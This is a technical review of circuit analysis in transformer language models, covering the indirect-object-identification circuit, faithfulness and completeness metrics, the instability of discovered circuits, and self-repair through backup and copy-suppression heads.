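The last figure comes from the role-swapping experiment described earlier. Inverting the position signal lowered the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, while inverting the token signal lowered it by about 2. The heads therefore mainly pass on position. The position seems to be relative, because patching from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the name left the logit difference almost unchanged.

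The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values identified four heads that act at the second "John". The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the word after it. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which have less distinct attention patterns. Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" showed that the induction heads depend on two previous-token heads.

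Wang and colleagues then altered the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the signal in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the repeated name had less than 8% of that effect, so these heads supply the position and not the name.

| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | mark the word as following "John" |
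| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | signal the repetition and its location |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | signal the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
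| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | take over if the name movers are ablated |

These 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the circuit includes each head only at the position where it acts.

The evidence is stronger for some roles than for others. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads detect matching words or copy positions. Despite their name, the induction heads here signal a location instead of predicting the next word, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how.

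The circuit also contains no MLPs. Wang and colleagues left all of them running, because only attention moves information between positions and the task consists largely of moving names. Ablating the MLPs one at a time did little harm, except for the first, whose removal reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating all the later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the MLPs, and the circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

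### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when every head outside circuit $C$ is mean-ablated, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|\ \text{is small}$$

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. An appendix table in the same paper gives a logit difference of 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would be only 74% of the model's.

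A circuit can be faithful and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical groups of heads and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one group would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{is small for every}\ K\subseteq C$$

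If $K$ is the group of heads in the circuit, removing it leaves the circuit empty while the model still works, so the test shows that the circuit is missing other heads that can do the task.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and all the differences were small. They then built subsets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. It reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit failed the completeness test. These subsets mixed heads such as 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2 from several classes, so they did not show which part was missing.

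Minimality requires every head to matter in at least one context:

$$\text{for every}\ v\in C\ \text{there is a}\ K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}\ \text{such that}\ |F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|\ \text{is large}$$

All 26 heads passed, but the standard was low. Wang and colleagues chose a favourable $K$ for each head and required a change of only 1% of the model's logit difference. For example, with the name movers and negative name movers already removed, removing backup head 9.0 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. A change in either direction counted. With 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Applying the same search to heads outside the circuit would show how many also pass.

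Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and only two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. One likely reason is that it left out the two negative name movers, which work against the right name. The smaller circuit did worse on completeness when tested with random subsets and whole classes of heads, though the targeted search found similarly large differences for both circuits. Choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the smaller circuit, even though it left out more of the heads the model uses.

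### How the faithfulness score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tests the same IOI circuit in different ways. It measures faithfulness as the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit preserves.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | much higher |
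| Use resampled values instead of means | lower, though not significantly when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts to get the replacement value | higher |
| Use only prompts in which the right name comes second | higher than when it comes first |
| Average the percentages of single prompts instead of dividing the average logit differences | much higher |

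The original claim specified the connections between heads and the positions where they act, so Miller and colleagues think that ablating every connection outside the circuit, at specific positions, represents it best. This test gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by ablating whole heads.

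As with patching scores, prompts with small logit differences can dominate an average of percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5.0 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 4.0 and 0.6. The circuit's total is 88% of the model's (4.6/5.2), but the separate percentages are 80% and 300%, which average 190%.

Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

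Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They defined a circuit's score as its change in output between a clean and a corrupted prompt, divided by the model's change, and measured how far that score was from a perfect 1. The worst scores came from prompts where the model's output barely changed. On those prompts, the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than on others. For one prompt about verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the distance from 1 rose from 0.267 with a 31-connection circuit to about 80 with a larger circuit.

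Tiny denominators explain the outliers better than the spread among ordinary prompts. GPT-2 small favours the right name on almost all IOI prompts, usually by a wide margin, so tiny denominators are unlikely to account for the 50-point range across the middle half of prompts.

The correct circuit can even depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues showed this with a small transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information, so the circuit can omit the connection, but zeroing destroys it, so the circuit must include the connection. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct when testing three automated search methods that used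 resampling, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods with the resampling circuit instead, all three could recover it perfectly.

They made a similar point with a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample-ablating it gave 0%, because each replacement activation came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The lowest score to expect from a circuit therefore also depends on the type of ablation.

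The seven circuit studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different combinations of these choices, so a circuit that scores 90% in one paper is not necessarily better than one that scores 80% in another.

### Whether a circuit is unique

The 13-head and 26-head circuits were both faithful to the same model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many circuits can explain one behaviour by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted.

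In one such network, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly. Méloux and colleagues also looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, which gave about 45,500 explanations in all. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

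In a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the practical problem, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate. The networks also had no attention heads, so the result doesn't show how many circuits a transformer has for a given task. Still, it shows that reproducing a model's answers perfectly is not enough to identify one mechanism, even with an exhaustive search. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not identify a single mechanism either.

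### How much discovered circuits vary

Researchers now often find circuits automatically, by estimating the effect of each connection with attribution patching and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the results are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, verb agreement and the greater-than task. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

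$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0.

| What changed | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn with replacement from the same dataset | 0.561 |
| A newly generated dataset | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of 20 connections share about 14. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. Oddly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. This may be partly because redrawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, which reduces each dataset's variety. The paraphrasing figure also excludes verb agreement.

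Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings for the greater-than task gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections with an overlap of 0.086, which means they shared only three connections. For IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of six and nine connections that shared one.

Some of this disagreement is between poor explanations. The IOI circuits in that model had between 3 and 12 connections, and their answers differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of prompts. Different settings can easily select different fragments when none of them does the task. The greater-than circuits are better evidence of instability, because the two with an overlap of 0.086 gave different answers from the model on only about 20% of prompts.

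Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues patched individual connections in GPT-2 small and measured the effects directly instead of estimating them with gradients. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With the gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean.

Wu and colleagues reduced the part of the instability that comes from the estimate. A common refinement of attribution patching moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ equal steps and averages the gradients along the way. For an activation $a$ and a measure $m$, its score is

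$$\frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_k$$

This treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change that actually occurs at that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Suppose the gradient is 1 at the first of two steps, when the activation stays at 0, and 0 at the second, when the activation rises to 2. The new score is 0, but the usual score is 1, even though the activation changed only when it could not affect the measure. Wu and colleagues drew new samples of prompts for four models and three tasks. Across samples, the new method's circuits overlapped with each other as much as or more than the usual method's did.

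Even with a better estimate, the circuit still depended on the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none across groups. Circuits for IOI and the greater-than task also varied by template. In one case, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another.

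This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, because the studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between prompts, and they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in countless ways. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a circuit averaged over several templates may not be the one the model uses for any of them.

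These results all concern circuits of connections found by gradient-based methods. They don't measure how much a hand-built circuit, with separate evidence for each head, would change if another team repeated the work.

### Published circuits as an answer key

Researchers who automate this work often check the results against published circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, that runs experiments on the components of a known circuit and describes what each one does. On six published analyses, its descriptions often matched the human ones. But Haklay and colleagues found several reasons not to take a match as proof of success, or a mismatch as proof of error.

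Published descriptions of heads may be wrong or incomplete. One study of IOI in Pythia-160M called head 2.6 a previous-token head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. It may do so more consistently on IOI prompts, but the label doesn't describe its general behaviour.

Claude could also list the IOI circuit's classes and most of its heads correctly from its training data, without running any experiments, though it wrongly included 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. Haklay and colleagues tested whether the system relied on this memorized information by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The system therefore used the experimental results, but the test can't rule out that memorized information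 helped when they were partly scrambled.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether heads in the same class are interchangeable. They swapped query and key weights between two heads, and separately value and output weights, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to others in their own class than to heads in other classes.

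| Circuit | Published classes | Random classes |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.24 |

The published classes are clearly better than random ones, but scores this close to zero mean the boundaries between them are weak. Swapping also tests only one sense of "same function", since two heads in different layers could do the same job on different inputs without being interchangeable.

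### What a high faithfulness score supports

The 87% for the IOI circuit supports the claim that these 26 heads are sufficient for the model to keep most of its average preference for the right name on prompts from Wang and colleagues' templates. In this test, only those heads, at their stated positions, respond to the names in the prompt, but all the MLPs still run and the other heads still supply their average outputs.

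The faithfulness score doesn't show that the intact model relies on these heads. To test that, the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves everything else in place. If the model can still do the task, it has another way to produce the answer. If it fails, it needs something in the circuit, but not necessarily every head. The score also doesn't depend on the roles assigned to individual heads, so those roles need separate evidence, such as the copying test for the name movers.

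## Heads that compensate for or oppose other heads

After a head that directly supplies the right answer is ablated, a model can still favour that answer by almost the same margin. The ablation changes the input to later components, whose outputs may then change to offset the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. A small ablation effect therefore does not show that a head does little in the intact model.

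### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair is the direct effect that an ablation removes minus the total drop in the model's output. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 logits directly to the logit difference, and ablating it lowers the difference by 0.8. The rest of the model has compensated for 1.2 logits, or 60% of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

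$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2. The formula also allows for a replacement value that has an effect of its own. If a resampled output still contributes 0.1 logits, the ablation removes only 1.9, and the repair is 1.1.

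The meaning of the sign depends on whether the head helps or opposes the right answer. Suppose a head has a direct effect of −0.5 on the right answer's logit, but removing it raises that logit by only 0.1. The result is −0.4, which means the rest of the model has compensated for the missing opposition. For a helpful head, a negative result means later components worked worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and do not count it as repair. The formula gives only the net change, so if removing a head strengthens one later component and disables another, the result may show no repair at all.

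### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in GPT-2 small. When they removed the three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), the model could still do the task, and the eight backup name movers contributed more to the right name than before.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the three name movers on IOI prompts from a single template and measured how the direct contributions changed.

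| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The ablation removed 2.52 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28, so changes elsewhere in the model offset about 89% of the loss. The backup heads' contribution rose by 1.11, which is about half of this offset. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. Two of these heads oppose the right name, so part of the rise may be weaker opposition, but the published totals don't separate that part from the rest.

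The name "backup" is only partly accurate, because as a group these heads already helped in the intact model. Head 10.6, for example, contributed 0.07 logits before the ablation and 0.21 after it. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, receive the same input and write the same vectors after the ablation as before, because they are in the same layer as two of the ablated heads (9.6 and 9.9) and in an earlier layer than the third (10.0). Their effect on the answer can change only because later components, or the final normalisation, process those vectors differently.

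Removing the heads in groups exposes the redundancy that single ablations miss:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Either group looks nearly dispensable while the other is present. Removing both reduces the logit difference by almost twice the sum of their separate effects, but about half of the original difference remains, so the model has other ways to favour the right name besides these eleven heads.

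### Whole layers and ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. Using prompts about facts, they ablated whole layers instead of single heads, and later layers made up for part of the loss. Some of this compensation came from late MLPs that normally erase part of what earlier layers have written, and that erase less when those layers write less.

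Both results came from narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore tested single heads on ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. They found the same in other model families and sizes, mainly in later layers. To compare models, they used only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because most heads have a sizeable effect on few tokens.

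The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still did some harm on average. It also varied widely by token. On some tokens later components repaired nothing, and on others they overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how the logit changed when Rushing and Nanda ablated the head. McGrath and colleagues had found a similarly weak relation when they ablated whole layers. Because it also appeared with single heads, the size of the layer ablations was not the only cause.

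A head with an average repair of 60% can have no repair on half its tokens and 120% on the rest. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They traced part of it to small sets of MLP neurons that stop erasing a head's output when the head is ablated, though the neurons differed between prompts.

### Repair by normalisation

Some repair requires no response from any head or MLP. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$, proportional to the stream's length. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing else after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

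$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, which means the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda tested this in Pythia-160M, where attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no MLP follows the last attention layer. On the 2% of tokens where one head in that layer had its largest direct effect, the scaling factor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the layer could raise the correct token's logit even when that head had been increasing it. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of all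 repair.

This share depends on the measure. Rescaling multiplies a logit difference and a single logit by the same factor, but the logit difference is usually much smaller, so it changes less. In the example above, if the logit difference is 3 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, rescaling adds 0.06 instead of 0.30. As expected, normalisation matters less in studies of the IOI task. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling factors at their values from the intact model, the backup heads kept about 81% of the growth in their effect.

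### Negative heads and copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 to explain why the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right name. If the model is about to predict a word that already appears in the prompt, head 10.7 attends to that earlier word and makes the prediction less likely. In the IOI task, this works as follows:

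1. The name movers in layer 9 write "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position.
2. Head 10.7 forms its query from that stream, so the query matches the key at the earlier "Mary".
3. The head attends to "Mary", and its output lowers the logit of "Mary".

Head 10.7 suppresses the name that the name movers promote, so its effect depends on their output. McDougall and colleagues found that without that output, suppression heads attend about equally to the two names. Ablating the name movers therefore also removes much of the suppression.

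Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 logits and a suppression head subtracts 0.6. Removing the name mover weakens the suppression to 0.1, so the logit difference falls by 1.5 instead of 2.0. The formula gives a repair of 0.5, even though no other head has taken over the copying. It gives a positive repair both when backup heads add support and when suppression heads subtract less.

Removing head 10.0 can affect head 11.10 but not head 10.7, because a head's output reaches only later layers.

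Kadem and Zheng's review calls head 9.9 a suppressor, but it is a name mover, so its direct effect has the opposite sign from the one the label implies.

### Model size and the number of heads removed

The IOI comparison between Pythia models in Gupta and colleagues separates the sources of repair. They define

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, and $H$ is the fall in the logit difference. $R$ is the suppression released by copy-suppression heads, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. Total repair is $R+B+N$.

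When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten heads with the largest direct contributions in GPT-2 XL, they measured 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from suppression heads subtracting less, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation. The suppression heads subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so weakening them could not restore much more than that. When the researchers removed 20 or more heads, other components contributed at least twice as much repair as the weakened suppression heads. Normalisation never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 removed heads it slightly increased the harm.

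Gupta and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the point where each had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution, estimating between steps where necessary. That loss was about an eighth of the intact logit difference in both the smallest and largest models, so the comparison is also fair in relative terms.

| Logits, approximate | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
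| Suppression released | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Other components and normalisation | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fall in the logit difference | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The negative fall means that the smaller model gave the right name a slightly larger advantage after the damage. Most of the gap between the models comes from suppression. Copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, a quarter of the logit difference, but only 0.2 in the intact 12B model, so the larger model had less suppression that damage could remove.

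Other heads also compensated less in the larger models. In a further test with about 0.8 logits removed, their net response offset around 80% of what remained after the release in the 410M model, but only 9% in the 12B model. The decline was abrupt, from a large response in the three smallest models to one that offset only about a tenth from 2.8B upward. The larger models still had backup heads, since the responses of selected heads protected the answer at every size.

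Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overshoot and then correct themselves. They converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, as if the model ended there. In the four smaller models, the logit difference rose above its final value and then fell. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the output. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together during training. This fits the idea that suppression heads exist to correct the overshoot, but the researchers did not test it by intervening in training.

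The trend may not hold for other tasks. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair across model sizes on ordinary text, but did not compare the models at equal amounts of damage. Repeating the decomposition on other tasks would show whether larger models repair less in general or only use less suppression when they retrieve names.

### Searching for dormant backups

An ordinary ablation ranking misses backup heads because they matter little while the heads they replace are working. Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, ablates every candidate head twice. The researcher first ablates it in the intact model, then ablates it again after removing a chosen set of heads $S$, such as the three name movers. The score for head $u$ is the growth in its effect:

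$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in all the logits from removing $u$ alone, and $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ is the change from removing $u$ after $S$. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as its variance over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, so a change that shifts every logit equally has size zero.

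A head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.09 after the name movers are removed scores 0.08. A head with an effect of 0.50 both before and after scores zero, however important it is. A suppression head should tend to score below zero, since it has less to suppress without the name movers. The subtraction therefore helps distinguish backup heads from generally important heads and from suppression heads.

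Gong and colleagues scored the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers and checked whether the eight known backups ranked highly. They measured this by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and the best standard attribution score from the intact model reached 0.815. Both figures appear in the paper's abstract and main text, but the appendix gives 0.665 for the same baseline. Conditional co-ablation does better in either case, but it is unclear by how much.

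The result depends on which heads the researchers remove first. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them harmed the task and changed the output overall. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the method scored only about 0.40 on new prompts.

Even with an AUC of 0.941, the ranking has limited precision because only eight of the 141 heads are positives. The top eight contained four of the known backups, while chance would give fewer than one. The other four are false positives if the published labels are complete, but the labels may be incomplete. Gong and colleagues identified five likely backups from where heads attend and what they copy, without removing any name movers. Three were known backups, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, also appeared to contribute to repair.

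Some measurements on the intact model also scored well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96. Both scores are higher because all eight backups are in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues compared only heads in those layers, the two scores fell to about 0.78 and 0.79, while conditional co-ablation still scored 0.91.

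The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed heads with four different roles and measured how much of the repair came from each remaining head. The rank correlation between the conditional score and this measure was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the main induction heads along with heads chosen by the method did more damage than removing them along with random heads. Choosing heads by an attribution score from the intact models worked slightly better on average, causing 6.86 times the damage of random heads, compared with 6.70 times for the method.

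### Repair as a fixed response

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that a compensating component responds to another component all the time, by a fixed amount per unit of signal, rather than switching on as a backup when the other fails. On their account, ablation reduces the signal and so makes the response visible.

To test this, they treat an ablation as a dose. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, one true and one false, and ask the model for a verdict. Let a component have activation $a(x)$ on the current prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner. With midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$, setting the activation to any value $v$ corresponds to a dose

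$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the partner prompt.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so $m=2$ and $\Delta=-2$. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, which is further towards "false" than the false statement itself. Replacing it with a dataset average of 2.2 gives a dose of 0.2. If the activations on the two statements were 2.1 and 1.9, zero ablation would give a dose of −20. The same ablation can therefore be a very different intervention on different prompts.

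Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each, they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the dose to this core and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$: how far the margin for the right verdict fell when $r$ took the value it would have on the partner prompt. Between the doses −1 and +1, they propose the law

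$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The first term, own, is the contribution that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the response to the core's signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If own is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the core carries no signal, and 4 when the core's signal is reversed. In an ablation study, the component would appear to compensate for the loss of the core's signal, although it responds to the core by the same rule in all three cases.

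The law fitted 68 of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 52 of them as counterweights. These components were single neurons or single directions in the output of an MLP or head, rather than whole heads. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91% of the variation at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. The fit needed separate values of *own* for true and false statements. Without them, it failed in Mistral. Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the law, all as counterweights.

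They found signs of the coupling in the weights alone. $|\gamma_r|$ tended to be larger when the core's output more closely matched the input a component responds to, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the match predicted a component's overall effect in the intact model about as well, so the correlation is not specific evidence for the response to the core.

Apart from the IOI results, all of this evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about models in general. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components they checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported as possible, but the two studies measured different things.

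### What would decide between the two accounts

The two accounts disagree less than their terms suggest. "Counterweight" describes the slope of a line and need not mean that a component works against the right answer. Head 10.6, which helps a little in the intact IOI circuit and more without the name movers, could be a counterweight with a large positive own term. Both accounts predict that its effect will grow when the name movers are removed. Even in a purely linear network, a head that received an opposing signal from the name movers would follow the dose law exactly and could have a positive conditional score, so a high score is not evidence of a switch.

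The accounts predict different responses to a small reduction in signal. A dormant backup should hardly respond until the reduction passes some threshold, whereas a fixed coupling should respond in proportion from the start. Gong and colleagues have relevant data because they also weakened the name movers in steps. The last column gives the average harm from ablating a single backup head at each step.

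| Share of name-mover output removed | Logit difference | Extra drop from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 |

On average, the backup effect rises by almost the same amount at each step, as expected if the coupling is fixed. But the average would also rise smoothly if heads took over abruptly at different points on different prompts, such as at 20% on some and 80% on others. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted their lines to averages over prompts, so their results have the same limitation.

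Dose curves for single heads on single prompts would settle this question, particularly with several small doses near the intact state. Researchers could also estimate each head's slope from a 5% reduction in the name movers' output and use it to predict that head's response to their complete removal. If these slopes identified the backup heads as accurately as full removal does, there would be no need to assume a dormant state. If they missed heads that respond strongly to removal, the fixed-response account would be incomplete.

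Tests should also cover doses below −1. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off there, and they claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1, but zero ablation can fall well outside that range. The law may therefore describe moderate interventions accurately but not fully explain the deletion experiments that revealed self-repair. The three reachable IOI heads that did not fit the law are another reason to doubt that one rule covers every case.

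### Checking for self-repair

The simplest check for compensation is to compare each head's direct effect with its total effect, using the same prompts and replacement value. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that later components compensate when the head is ablated. Ranking heads by total effect alone would have placed the name movers far too low.

When the two effects differ, freezing later components can show where the repair comes from. Take the head with a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.8:

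1. Ablate the head with all later heads, MLPs and normalisation factors held at their intact values. The logit difference should fall by 2.0.
2. Let only the normalisation factors change. If the fall is now 1.7, normalisation repairs 0.3.
3. Let the known suppression heads respond as well. If the fall is 1.3, they release another 0.4.
4. Let everything respond. The fall is 0.8, so the remaining components repair 0.5.

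The split can depend on the order of these steps because the components affect one another. Repeating the test in a different order is safer than treating one set of shares as exact.

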